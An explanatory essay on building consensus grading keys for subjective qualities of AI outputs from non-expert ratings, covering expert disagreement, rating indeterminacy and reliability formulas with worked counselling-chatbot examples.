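# Grading keys for subjective qualities of AI outputs, built from non-expert ratings

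## What a grading key is and the case for building one without experts

A grading key is the standard by which a grader scores a piece of work. For an arithmetic test, the key is a list of right answers, and anyone who can read can apply it. Developers of AI systems also want to score qualities that have no right answer in that sense, such as how empathetic, creative or tactful a model's output is. A panel of experts usually sets the standard for these qualities. Psychologists who build tests can instead ask a large number of non-experts and average their ratings.

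Suppose a company has 1,000 replies that its chatbot wrote to people describing a personal trouble, and it wants to know how much emotional support each reply gives, on a scale from 1 (none) to 7 (a great deal). It can hire 30 people with no training in counselling and 10 counselling students, and all of them can rate every reply. It also knows three practising counsellors, who have time to rate only 50 replies.

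### Two forms of key

One form of key is a set of sample outputs with target scores. Suppose a woman writes that her sister has stopped speaking to her. The reply "That sounds painful, the more so because you were close. What happened?" might have a score of 6.2, and the reply "All families fight. Keep busy and it will pass" a score of 1.9. Samples like these, called anchor outputs, have agreed scores and show graders what those scores mean. To score a new reply, a grader looks for the anchors it most resembles.

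A key can also be a rubric, which puts the standard into words as a list of criteria, their weights and descriptions of the score levels. For the 1,000 replies it might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | A score of 1 | A score of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the feeling the person described | 0.4 | Passes over it | Names it and ties it to the person's own details |
| Holds back advice until the person wants it | 0.3 | Opens with instructions | Asks first, or offers one suggestion lightly |
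| Takes the trouble seriously | 0.2 | Makes light of it | Treats it as worth the person's distress |
| Points to other help where the trouble calls for it | 0.1 | Leaves a person in danger with nowhere to turn | Gives a specific place to turn |

A reply that scores 6, 2, 5 and 4 on these criteria gets 0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.4. The rubric shows why the reply lost points, which an anchor score alone does not. But someone has to write the rubric, either from professional knowledge or from an analysis of which outputs people preferred, and people can often tell a comforting reply from a cold one without being able to explain the difference.

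### Novices, intermediate raters and experts

A novice has no training or practice in the quality being judged, an intermediate rater has some, and an expert is a competent specialist. In the invented case, the 30 untrained people are novices, the 10 students are intermediate raters and the three counsellors are experts. Older writing calls an intermediate rater a journeyman, after the craftsman who has finished an apprenticeship but is not yet a master. "Novice" is a relative term here, since nearly everyone has tried to comfort a friend.

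Averaging the counsellors' ratings gives an expert key, and combining the ratings of many non-experts gives a consensus key. Both estimate the expert standard, which is the scores that competent counsellors would give on average if the company could ask enough of them. Three counsellors are a small sample of their profession, so when the two keys disagree about a reply, either key may be wrong.

### Reliability, validity, calibration and how to measure agreement

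Reliability is how closely another set of raters of the same kind would reproduce the scores. If the company hired a second group of 30 novices and their averages put the replies in a very different order, the first group's averages would be mostly noise.

Validity is how well the scores measure the quality they are meant to measure. Thirty novices could agree closely with one another and still be rating politeness or length instead, which would make their key reliable but not valid.

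Calibration means adjusting a key so that each score means the same thing as it would from an expert. If novices give a 6 where counsellors give a 4, the company has to convert the scores before it can use a counsellor's passing score.

Researchers measure agreement in several ways. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Weighted kappa compares the disagreement between two raters, or two keys, with the disagreement expected by chance, and it counts large gaps between scores more than small ones. Krippendorff's alpha works on the same principle but can be used with any number of raters, even if some of them skipped items. Kappa and alpha both equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

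If counsellors score five replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and novices' average scores for the same replies are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is a perfect 1 because the order and spacing match. Yet every novice score is two points too high, so the average squared gap is 4. Pairing the counsellors' and novices' scores at random would give an average squared gap of 8, so weighted kappa (with squared gaps as the weights) is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. For alpha, the chance gap comes from drawing two of the ten pooled scores at random. Its average square is 6.67, so alpha is 1 − 4/6.67 = 0.4. With a pass mark of 5, the counsellors would pass one reply and the novices three, so a high correlation doesn't show that two keys would pass the same outputs.

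The cutoff for an acceptable alpha is a convention. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) wanted an alpha of at least 0.67 between experts before trusting a written standard. Two experts reached 0.72 when judging whether AI answers about the news were politically neutral. They reached 0.65, just below that cutoff, when judging which way the non-neutral answers leaned.

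### Why experts are scarce

Part of the reason is that experts are expensive. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising top rates of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys to help train AI models, $170 for condensed matter physicists and $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. Mercor, a firm that places specialists with AI companies, claims an average of $86 an hour, according to Angelo's *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (2026). Some of the work is writing the keys themselves, which Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens to designing the bar exam.

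At Mercor's average rate and three minutes a reply, one counsellor would need 50 hours and $4,300 to mark all 1,000 replies, which a company could afford. Twenty counsellors, enough for a stable average rating, would cost $86,000, and the company would have to pay again for each new quality or batch of outputs. Finding twenty practising counsellors with 50 free hours each may well be harder than paying them.

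OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of how well AI models answer health questions, shows how much expert labour one key can require. Physicians wrote its criteria, each of which is a statement about the answer that carries positive or negative points. A grader marks whether the answer meets each one, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used this key to grade 3,474 of the AI-written overviews in Google's search results. The grading used 41,180 criteria, with a median of 12 per overview, and 35,028 of them each applied to only one conversation. HealthBench also includes 60,896 grades by physicians of 29,511 model responses, so that developers can check an automatic grader against doctors. At one minute per grade, which is probably too fast, those grades alone would have taken over 1,000 hours.

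Some benchmarks use more detailed keys than HealthBench. In a pilot for *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, most cases needed between 28 and 32 criteria, and physicians wrote the case-specific ones. Emotional support probably needs fewer, since one list of criteria may cover most troubles. But a key with 12 separate criteria for each of the 1,000 conversations would need 12,000 criteria, which is more than three counsellors with time for 50 replies could write.

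In some subjects, it is unclear who the experts are. Legree, Psotka and colleagues (2005), in *Using Consensus Based Measurement to Assess Emotional Intelligence*, imagine someone who wants to test the vocabulary of American colonists before Noah Webster has written a dictionary. Because common usage was the standard, a broad sample of educated colonists would have provided a better key than Oxford professors of English, the obvious authorities, who would have been poor judges of words like "hickory" and "skunk". One could similarly argue that people who receive emotional support know best what comforts them. The more modest case for consensus keys considered here takes the counsellors' judgement as the standard and depends on whether non-experts can match it.

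### Where the consensus key comes from

The idea grew out of work for the US Army. In the mid-1990s Peter Legree, a psychologist at the Army's research institute for the behavioural and social sciences, was studying a test for supervisors with 49 scenarios, each describing a problem between people, and 198 possible responses. A few experts and 193 test-takers rated how appropriate each response was. The plan was to use the test-takers' average ratings as a first draft of the key, then refine it using the ratings of more and more knowledgeable groups among them. The averages came so close to the experts' ratings that the refinement seemed unnecessary. Legree, Joseph Psotka and others later used such keys where they could find no real experts, for example on how much a driver should slow down when upset or when light rain falls on a curving road. They called the method consensus based measurement.

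The Army used its keys to score people. Soldiers whose ratings were near the average did well on the test. Grading AI outputs doesn't require this step, because the average rating of a reply is its score. The Army's most directly relevant evidence for AI outputs is therefore how closely the non-experts' key matched the experts' key, and it matters much less whether the two keys ranked soldiers similarly.

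### The argument in four premises

Put in general terms, the argument for replacing the expert key runs as follows.

1. Experts share a standard.
2. Each non-expert perceives that standard, with error.
3. The errors differ from rater to rater, so averaging removes them.
4. The averages sit on the experts' scale.

So the consensus key can replace the expert key. A simple model of a single rating shows what each premise contributes:

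rating = *a* + *c* × (expert standard) + (shared error) + (the rater's own error)

The first premise supplies the expert standard that the model refers to. If half of all counsellors prize listening and the other half prize practical next steps, their average is a score that hardly any counsellor holds. The second premise, that non-experts perceive the standard, means that *c* is above zero, so their ratings tend to rise when the experts' would. Averaging over 30 raters shrinks the last term, because one rater's harshness offsets another's leniency. It doesn't reduce the shared error, which is the mistake that many non-experts make in common about a given reply, so the third premise has to assume that this error is negligible. The fourth premise, that the ratings are on the experts' scale, means that *a* is 0 and *c* is 1. In the example with five replies, *a* was 2, and the novices passed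 two replies too many. A company needs the fourth premise to set a pass mark, but not to find out which of two chatbots is more supportive.

Legree and colleagues argue that untrained people can perceive the counsellors' standard because much practical knowledge comes from experience. Novices have had few relevant experiences, or odd ones, so their errors differ from person to person. Intermediate raters have each seen a different part of the field, and a large group of them may together have seen more of it than a few experts have. This reasoning applies to knowledge that people pick up by living and working, but not to what they learn from formal teaching. The chapter concedes that surveying students about a topic they have not yet covered would turn up little. Thirty novices might therefore be good at judging whether a reply is kind but bad at judging whether it gives the right dose of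 a drug.

The same chapter borrows the rule that the correlation between two people's ratings should equal the product of each person's correlation with the truth. Two novices who each correlate 0.5 with the truth should correlate only 0.25 with each other, while two experts at 0.9 should correlate 0.81. The rule holds only when the raters' errors are unrelated. Agreement would then be a sign of knowledge, even where no answer sheet exists. Novices who make the same mistake will agree more than the rule predicts and look more expert than they are.

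Whether novices' ratings can replace experts' then depends on how people's ratings change as they gain expertise. Their ratings of a given reply may draw closer together around the same average, in which case a large group of novices already gives the right average. Or the average itself may move. Converting the scale can correct for this if the average moves by the same amount for every reply, but not if it moves for only some replies. Legree and colleagues presented both patterns, and a mixture of the two, as possibilities, but acknowledged that they could say little about which kinds of question would show which pattern.

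Goldfarb and colleagues think the average does move. Their organisation, Forum AI, has a stake in the answer, since it builds automatic graders from expert judgement and spent several hundred hours interviewing experts to do it. They argue that crowds can label simple images but fail at tasks that need specialist knowledge. A novice judging an answer about an illness might look at its tone or length, while a clinician checks whether it gets the urgency right. Their experiment compared a grader built with experts' guidance against graders that AI coding agents designed on their own. It included no crowd of human raters, so the case against crowds rests on older research about expertise. That case is also weaker for emotional support than for medicine, because tone is a large part of what a counsellor would mark. But it is stronger when a reply warmly soothes a man who has hinted that he may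 harm himself and never asks him about it. Most of the 30 novices might give that reply a 6 and the counsellors a 2, and hiring 3,000 more novices would not bring the average down.

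## Whether experts share a standard

The argument for a consensus key assumes that experts share a standard. If counsellors don't, the 30 novices have no shared standard to approximate, however closely they agree with one another. Whether specialists could share a standard depends partly on what makes a score right, which for some qualities has little to do with specialists.

### What makes a score right

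Suppose a chatbot writes a joke about hospital paperwork for a night nurses' newsletter. A professional comedian finds it stale, but most of the nurses laugh. If the company wants to know whether these readers find the joke funny, the comedian is wrong. An expert on this kind of quality is someone who can predict an audience's reaction. A panel of comedians can only guess how the nurses will react, while a consensus key built from the ratings of 30 of them measures their reaction directly.

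In counselling, an expert is a trained practitioner whose judgement other practitioners respect. A man tells a chatbot that his wife wants to move abroad and asks what he should do. The chatbot gives no advice and asks what worries him about going. He may find this irritating, but many counsellors would give the reply a high score because they were trained to hold back advice until they understand the problem. A counsellor who believes in practical next steps might give it a lower score for leaving the man with nothing to do. The standard comes from the practice, so it can change as the profession's views change, and it can differ between schools of counselling.

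Whether a business idea is good depends on facts. If a chatbot proposes a phone app that detects spoiled milk from a photograph, the facts that matter are whether spoilage shows up in a photograph and whether enough people will pay for the app. An expert is someone whose forecasts about such facts come true, and ten investors who love the idea may all be wrong. But it can take years to find out, and nobody ever finds out if the app isn't built, so companies usually rely on the investors' opinions instead.

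Legree and colleagues imagine a vocabulary test for American colonists, which resembles the nurses' joke because the public's own usage is the standard. But someone still has to choose which public sets that standard. Legree and colleagues acknowledge that groups can understand a question differently. In one of their examples, some people would name Tel Aviv as the capital of Israel and others would name Jerusalem. Pooling the two groups would produce a key that misrepresents both. Similarly, the company needs separate keys for nurses and patients if nurses enjoy the joke and patients hate it.

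Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) argue in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* that the right judges also depend on what the scores are for. A film studio that wants to forecast ticket sales may do better to ask ordinary filmgoers than critics, but it would make little sense to ask the public how creative a new theory in nuclear engineering is. More eminent experts aren't always better either. Science teachers may be more suitable judges of a school science fair than Nobel laureates, because they know what children's projects are usually like.

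Emotional support involves all three kinds of quality. The person seeking support is the judge of whether a reply comforts her, and there is some evidence that novices' ratings come closer than experts' to those of support seekers. Counsellors are the judges of whether the reply is good counselling. Anyone can check whether the helpline number in it works by ringing it. A company that treats the counsellors' judgement as the standard has therefore chosen to score one of these qualities, and it could reasonably have chosen another.

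### Who counts as an expert

The psychologist Teresa Amabile faced this problem in the early 1980s, when she developed a way of scoring creativity called the consensual assessment technique. Judges rate a set of works independently and without a rubric, and the score is the average of their ratings. Under her definition, quoted in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* (Jeffries, 2012), a product is creative if appropriate observers who know the field independently agree that it is, but the definition doesn't specify who counts as appropriate.

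In an early test of the technique, Amabile had artists, art teachers and psychologists judge collages by 22 girls aged 7 to 11. According to Kaufman and colleagues, the artists' ratings correlated 0.65 with the art teachers' but only 0.44 with the psychologists'. The psychologists had no training in art, but they were experts of another sort because they understood children. Kaufman and colleagues consider 0.44 too low for one group to replace the other, since the two sets of ratings share only about 19% of their variance.

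These correlations are rough, though, because they are based on only 22 collages. By the usual formula for sampling error, the true correlation could lie between 0.02 and 0.73 for the artists and psychologists, and between 0.31 and 0.84 for the artists and art teachers. These ranges overlap too much to establish that the teachers agreed with the artists more than the psychologists did. The study is better treated as early evidence that different kinds of experts may not share a standard.

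One can also test raters by how they perform, instead of relying on their titles. David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a ratio for fields without right answers. It rests on the idea that a good judge gives different scores to different things and similar scores to the same thing on different occasions. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, define it as discrimination divided by inconsistency. To calculate it, a company needs only to have each rater score some items twice. Suppose two counsellors each rate four replies on two occasions:

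| Reply | Counsellor A | Counsellor B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, then 2 | 4, then 5 |
| 2 | 3, then 4 | 5, then 3 |
| 3 | 5, then 5 | 4, then 6 |
| 4 | 6, then 7 | 6, then 5 |

Counsellor A's average scores for the replies are 2, 3.5, 5 and 6.5. Their variance is 3.75, and we double it because each average comes from two ratings, so discrimination is 7.5. Inconsistency is the average variance between the two ratings of each reply, which is 0.25. The ratio is 7.5/0.25 = 30. For counsellor B, the same steps give 0.83/1.25 = 0.67. Random scoring would tend to give about 1, so B's ratings carry almost no information about these replies, regardless of B's qualifications. The ratio also depends on how varied the replies are, so the company should compare raters only on the same set.

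Weiss and colleagues tested the ratio on tasks with right answers. They had 20 students do sums in their heads under time pressure and 12 experienced golfers putt at a target, then ranked the participants by the ratio and by accuracy. The rankings correlated 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for putting. Ranking people by how close they came to the group's average answer matched accuracy well on both tasks. This is encouraging for consensus keys, although both groups were already reasonably competent.

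The link between the ratio and professional experience varies between studies. Weiss and colleagues cite a study in which ergonomists had higher ratios than other professionals when judging patients' risk of arm disorders. But Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, found no significant difference in ratios between qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students who rated the danger of flying in various weather conditions. They did find a link with experience in a second study, after changing the procedure. Either the ratio depends on how researchers set up the task, or flying hours are a poor guide to judgement about weather.

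A high ratio doesn't show that a rater is right. A person who scored replies only by word count would give each reply the same score every time, so inconsistency would be zero and the ratio infinite. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, make the same point with an astrologer who reasons consistently about the stars and predicts nothing. Weiss and colleagues accept this and consider a high ratio necessary for expertise but not sufficient. The test is therefore useful for ruling out bad judges. Each of the three counsellors could use 10 of their 50 ratings to re-mark replies they had marked a few weeks before. This would leave 40 different replies and give the company some idea of whose scores to trust.

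### How far specialists agree

Some of the most discouraging evidence comes from a study of business ideas. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,100 expert scores for 307 product ideas that AI systems had generated from patents. The experts had at least five years' experience in their field and scored the ideas on specificity, technical validity, innovativeness, competitive advantage, need for the product and market size. They all used the same rubric, which described every score level.

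Krippendorff's alpha was often close to zero, the level expected by chance. It ranged from −0.23 for need to 0.48 for market size among experts in language technology, and from −0.28 for technical validity to 0.46 for innovativeness among materials chemists. A negative value means that the experts disagreed more than chance would predict. Even the highest values are well below the 0.67 that Goldfarb and colleagues required before trusting a written standard.

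Some of this disagreement probably comes from the ideas being rated and the rating scale. Agreement coefficients fall when items are similar, because small differences of opinion are then large relative to the differences between items. The lowest two levels for specificity describe text that is incoherent or barely conveys an idea, which a modern language model seldom writes, so the experts may have had only two usable levels. Alpha for specificity was 0.06 in language technology and 0.04 in chemistry. For the other five qualities, experts scored only ideas that had passed an earlier screen, which would have removed some of the worst. The 1,000 chatbot replies may well vary more than these ideas did.

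Hirota and colleagues are more optimistic about coarse choices. For each expert, they listed the ideas that the expert scored above their median. For each pair of experts, they then divided the number of ideas on both lists by the number on at least one. They take the higher agreement on this measure as a sign that the experts share some sense of which ideas are strong. But the measure doesn't correct for chance. If two people each picked half the ideas at random, a quarter of the ideas would be on both lists and three quarters on at least one, for a score of 0.33. The published figures include 0.33 and 0.42 as well as 0.71, so the case for shared coarse judgement is strong for some qualities and weak for others.

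Experts can share a standard even when any two of them agree only weakly. Kaufman and colleagues had ten published poets rate the creativity of 205 short science-fiction poems by students, without a rubric. The reliability of the poets' average rating was 0.83, which means that another ten poets of the same kind would have put the poems in much the same order. For ten raters, that reliability implies a correlation of only about 0.3 between any two.

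The chemists' alpha of 0.46 for innovativeness would be high enough for a large panel to produce a stable average, but their alpha of −0.28 for technical validity would not. Expert agreement about business ideas depends on the criterion, so a company should check it separately for each criterion in its rubric.

### What experts leave out when they write down their criteria

If experts have a standard, the obvious way to learn it is to ask them. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested how much experts' answers help a language model imitate their scoring. Three language technology researchers and six IT industry workers had scored business proposals on the same six qualities. In a questionnaire, each expert described their background, stated their criteria for each quality and explained their scores for a few examples. Lin and colleagues then tried to make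 a small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, imitate each expert, and counted how often it gave exactly the expert's score.

The model's default scores were much closer to some experts' scores than to others'. Given only a general description of the task, the model matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's 2%. Lin and colleagues then used model editing, which changes selected parts of a model, to add information about each expert. With only the expert's background added, the match rate ranged from 20% to 39%. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered the rate for seven of the nine experts, by up to 13 percentage points, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. With explanations of examples added as well, the rate was below the background-only level for seven of the nine.

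Lin and colleagues suggest two reasons. Experts may rely on knowledge they can't put into words, as people do when they recognise a face. They also filled in the questionnaire after scoring, so they may have described a tidier process than the one they followed.

The method itself is a third possible cause. Researchers developed model editing mainly to change facts in a model, and a larger model might make better use of written criteria. The model's accuracy on innovativeness averaged only 4%, while random guessing among the five levels that Hirota and colleagues describe would have been right about 20% of the time. Accuracy that far below chance means the model has a strong bias of its own. Innovativeness was also among the qualities on which the experts in Hirota's data agreed most, so expert disagreement can't be the main reason for the failure there.

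Still, the result is a reason not to treat a rubric as the standard just because experts wrote it. Hirota and colleagues likewise found that models given only the written rubric agreed with the experts at close to chance level on many qualities, and did better after seeing examples of scored ideas. If the three counsellors write a rubric for emotional support, the company should treat it as a draft. It can have the counsellors score their 50 replies first, noting their reasons, and then check whether other people using the rubric give similar scores. When the rubric conflicts with the counsellors' scores, the scores are usually better evidence of what the counsellors value.

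Anchor outputs can convey some of what a key's wording misses, but the choice of anchors matters. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, a single scored example raised average accuracy from 16% to 22%, and accuracy peaked at 25% with six examples. The gain from a single example ranged from 2.5 to 8 percentage points, depending on which example was used.

An expert's scores contain some noise, even when they are recorded perfectly. When the experts re-scored some proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. These percentages are all multiples of 12.5%, so the number of re-scored cases may have been very small. But if counsellors are similarly inconsistent, two who hold exactly the same standard will often give the same reply different scores.

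### Outputs with more than one defensible score

Sometimes a single rater can see good reasons for several scores. Suppose a woman writes, "My mother died on Tuesday. I'm fine." The chatbot answers that it is sorry and is there if she wants to talk. If she wants to be left in peace, the reply deserves a 6. If "I'm fine" means the opposite, the reply may deserve a 4 for not asking more. A counsellor who has only these two messages can't tell which is true.

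Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It arises when the item lacks context, as the woman's message does, or when the instructions define the quality incompletely. For instance, if a rubric rewards taking a person's problem seriously, raters have to decide for themselves whether a gentle joke counts against a reply.

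Most rating tasks make people choose one score anyway, which loses information. Suppose half the raters answer yes and half answer no when asked whether a reply is supportive. They may belong to two camps, each sure of its view, or they may all think both answers are reasonable and have picked one at random. Guerdan and colleagues proved that single answers can't distinguish these cases, no matter how many raters take part, unless the instructions tell raters what to choose when several answers seem right.

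Their remedy is to ask raters for every answer they could defend. If the 10 counselling students did this for the reply to the grieving woman, 2 might accept a score of 3, 8 a score of 4, 9 a score of 5 and 7 a score of 6. The key should then record those shares, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, along with the average and a note on what made the reply hard to score. A grader who gives the reply a 2 has made a much bigger mistake than one who gives it a 4 or a 6. If the key held only the average, about 5, the company would treat the 4 as an error.

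This can change which automatic grader a company chooses. Across 11 rating tasks and nine language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a grader by its agreement with people's single answers could lead to one that performed as much as 31% worse than the grader their own method selected. In an example about toxic comments, the model that came second to last on the usual measure did best once they allowed for several defensible answers. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because the existing datasets contained only single answers, so they had to assume how often a person who chose one answer would have accepted the other, and they tried a range of values.

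Raters need more effort to give every defensible score, so it is simpler for the company to remove the doubt in advance where it can. For example, it could tell raters to assume that a person who writes to the chatbot wants to talk, which would settle most of the argument about the grieving woman. Where it can't remove the doubt, it could ask for every defensible score on a small sample. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, 100 items with both a single answer and the full set of defensible answers were enough to correct the rest nearly as well as complete data would have.

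### Whether disagreement makes every key arbitrary

A sceptic could say that the project fails if experts disagree, because the experts' key would then depend on which experts the company happened to hire, and nobody could call a consensus key wrong for differing from it.

This objection treats all disagreement alike, but experts lack a common standard only when they value different things. A strict counsellor and a lenient one may rank the replies in the same order, in which case the company can convert one's scores to the other's scale. If counsellors change their minds from month to month, averaging their scores removes much of the noise. And three counsellors who give a reply 4, 5 and 6 may each regard the other two scores as reasonable.

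Hirota and colleagues have some evidence that experts seem to have steady views of their own about business ideas. They gave language models examples of one expert's past scores and asked them to predict that expert's other scores. For most qualities, the predictions were better than when the examples came from other experts. Differences in strictness could explain that improvement, since a model can learn from the examples how often an expert gives high marks. But on five of the six qualities, the models also got better at predicting which ideas an expert would score above that expert's own median, which strictness can't explain.

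Averaging such views can produce a score that matches nobody's view. One idea in the study applied a patented software-customisation method to medical records. An expert gave it 2 out of 5 for innovativeness because hospitals already use similar systems. A model given this expert's past scores also gave it a 2, while a model given a mixture of other experts' scores gave it a 4.

If the counsellors disagree in this way about advice, the company has to choose between their standards or keep a separate key for each. It can base the choice on considerations such as who uses the chatbot and whether they can also see a human counsellor. The choice may matter less if the company mainly wants to catch bad replies, because it can then use a key on which the experts agree only about the worst ones. Counsellors who disagree about whether to offer practical steps would probably all give a low score to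 "All families fight. Keep busy and it will pass."

For some criteria, however, the experts showed no shared standard. Alpha for competitive advantage was −0.08 among the language technology experts and −0.02 among the chemists. In Hirota and colleagues' prediction test with GPT-5 mini, an expert's own past scores helped no more than other people's. The rubric may be the cause. It gave a 3 to an idea that was hard to copy but didn't depend on the patent, and a 2 to one that depended on the patent but was easy to copy, and it is not obvious why the first should be better. Adding raters won't fix such a scale, so the company would have to rewrite or drop the criterion.

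## Averaging, reliability and the number of raters needed

Even where counsellors share a standard, non-experts have to perceive it for their ratings to be useful. A single novice may perceive it very badly. She may have just quarrelled with her sister and mark down every reply that recommends patience, or she may be bored by the four-hundredth reply. The argument for a consensus key still holds as long as her ratings tend to rise when the counsellors' would and her errors differ from other people's. The company can then calculate how many novices it needs.

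### How averaging removes random error

In the simplest model, a rating is the reply's true score plus the rater's own error. Call the variance of the true scores across replies *T* and the variance of the errors *E*, and suppose the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other. Two novices' ratings then have nothing in common except the true score, so the correlation between them is the share of the variance that comes from true scores:

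ρ = *T* / (*T* + *E*)

If a single novice rater has a reliability of 0.15, real differences between replies account for only 15% of the variance in that novice's ratings.

Now average the ratings of *k* novices. The true score is the same for all of them, so averaging leaves it alone, while the variance of the error falls to *E*/*k*. The average of one group of *k* novices therefore correlates with the average of another such group at *T* / (*T* + *E*/*k*). If we set the total variance of a single rating to 1, *T* equals ρ and *E* equals 1 − ρ, and multiplying top and bottom by *k* gives

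reliability of the average = *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula, after Charles Spearman and William Brown, who both published it in 1910.

For 30 novices with a single-rater reliability of 0.15, the formula gives 4.5/5.35 = 0.84. For three counsellors at 0.45, it gives 1.35/1.90 = 0.71. The novices' average would be more reproducible, although each counsellor is three times as reliable as each novice. The table also includes counselling students, with an assumed reliability of 0.30.

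| Number of raters | Novices (0.15) | Students (0.30) | Counsellors (0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The first 10 novices account for most of the reliability. The next 20 add 0.20, and another 70 add only about 0.1.

The ratio of true variance to error variance gives a quick way to compare kinds of rater. It equals the reliability divided by one minus the reliability, and it grows in proportion to the number of raters. The ratio is 0.18 for one novice and 0.82 for one counsellor. In terms of random error, one counsellor is therefore equivalent to about 4.6 novices, and three counsellors to about 14.

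The correlation between two raters is often higher than 0.15. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of how creatively language models draw, took its target from an earlier collection of 11,075 drawings rated by 50 people. Two people's creativity ratings of the same drawing correlated 0.39, so with a median of eight ratings per drawing, the average rating had a reliability of 0.84. To plan its own ratings, *PainterBench* solved the formula for the number of raters. A reliability of 0.75 requires 3(1 − ρ)/ρ raters, rounded up, which is 5 raters at a correlation of 0.39 and 17 at 0.15. Since a pilot only gives an estimate of ρ, it is sensible to plan with the low end of that estimate. With the number of raters in *PainterBench*, the creativity ratings have a reliability of 0.85 at the best estimate of ρ and 0.76 at the lower bound.

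Single-rater reliability was higher still among people who judged interpretations written by language models. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports values between 0.49 and 0.55 for accuracy, nuance and coherence. A company's own novices may be less reliable, but the company can check by having them rate a few dozen replies.

Moffit (2018), in *Fuzzier constructs in content analysis*, compared ratings from six graduate-level researchers and 96 people from an online crowd. Both groups rated the same texts for psychological qualities with blurred boundaries. Random groups of six crowd members were about as reliable as groups of three researchers, and their accuracy was not significantly different. When Moffit chose crowd members by set criteria instead of at random, groups of three were enough. The ratio of two random crowd members to one researcher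 is rough, because it comes from a master's thesis with only six experts.

### The assumption of independent errors

This arithmetic assumes that raters' errors are independent, and "true score" here means whatever the raters have in common. If most novices like long replies, that preference raises the correlation between their ratings and counts as part of the true score. A reliability of 0.84 is therefore the expected correlation between the average of these 30 novices and the average of another 30. If novices had no errors in common, their average would correlate √0.84 = 0.92 with the counsellors' expert standard. With shared errors, the correlation would be lower, and adding novices would bring it closer to a ceiling below 1.

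The way the company runs the ratings can also make raters' errors correlated. Novices who see each other's scores will copy some of each other's mistakes. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, repeats a warning that training judges until they are forced to agree may have a similar effect. Reliability would then rise, but the ratings might be no better.

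The added raters have to resemble the first ones, too. Suppose the company measures a reliability of 0.15 among ten volunteers who care about mental health, then hires 20 more people who click through the replies as fast as they can. The average of all 30 won't reach 0.84. Reliability also falls when the replies are all about equally good, as it probably did for the business ideas, because *T* is then small. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a reliability of at least 0.80 on every quality except safety calibration, where it was 0.60. Nearly all the models scored close to the maximum on that quality, so the raters had little to tell apart.

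### Consistency and absolute agreement

Stemler notes that adding a fixed amount to a strict judge's scores can make up for her strictness, but this won't be enough if she also avoids the ends of the scale.

Whether strictness counts as error depends on what the scores are for, so the usual measure of reliability comes in two versions. An intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from the things people rated. The consistency version leaves out differences in strictness. The absolute agreement version counts them as error. To calculate either, one has to split the variance among outputs, raters and whatever is left. Suppose three counselling students rate four replies:

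| Reply | Student A | Student B | Student C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The variance of the four reply averages is 3.33. Each is an average of three ratings, so we multiply by 3 and get 10. The variance of the three students' averages is 1. Each is an average of four ratings, so we multiply by 4 and get 4. If ratings depended only on the reply's quality and the student's strictness, each rating would equal the reply's average plus the student's average minus the overall average. Student A's rating of reply 1 would then be 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, but it is 2, which leaves a remainder of 1. The squared remainders add up to 8, and dividing by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 gives 1.33.

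The other two figures include some of this leftover variance, so we subtract it. The variance components are then (10 − 1.33)/3 = 2.89 for replies, (4 − 1.33)/4 = 0.67 for students and 1.33 for the remainder. For a single student, the consistency version is 2.89/(2.89 + 1.33) = 0.68, and the absolute version is 2.89/(2.89 + 0.67 + 1.33) = 0.59. For the average of all three students, we divide the error terms by 3, which raises the consistency version to 0.87 and the absolute version to 0.81.

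The remainder mixes two things. Student B may particularly like reply 4, which is an interaction between rater and output, or may just have been in a good mood at the time. Only a second round of ratings could separate the two effects, but more students will average out both.

Suppose the 30 novices' ratings have variance components of 0.30 for replies, 0.50 for strictness and 1.70 for the remainder. Their single-rater consistency is then 0.30/2.00 = 0.15, as before. If all 30 rate every reply and the company only wants to rank the replies, it can ignore strictness. But if each reply goes to three different novices, a reply may score well only because its three raters were lenient. The company should then use the absolute figure for three novices, 0.29, instead of the consistency figure, 0.35. The absolute figure also matters for a pass mark, but it measures only whether novices agree with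 each other about the level, and they could all be two points more generous than the counsellors.

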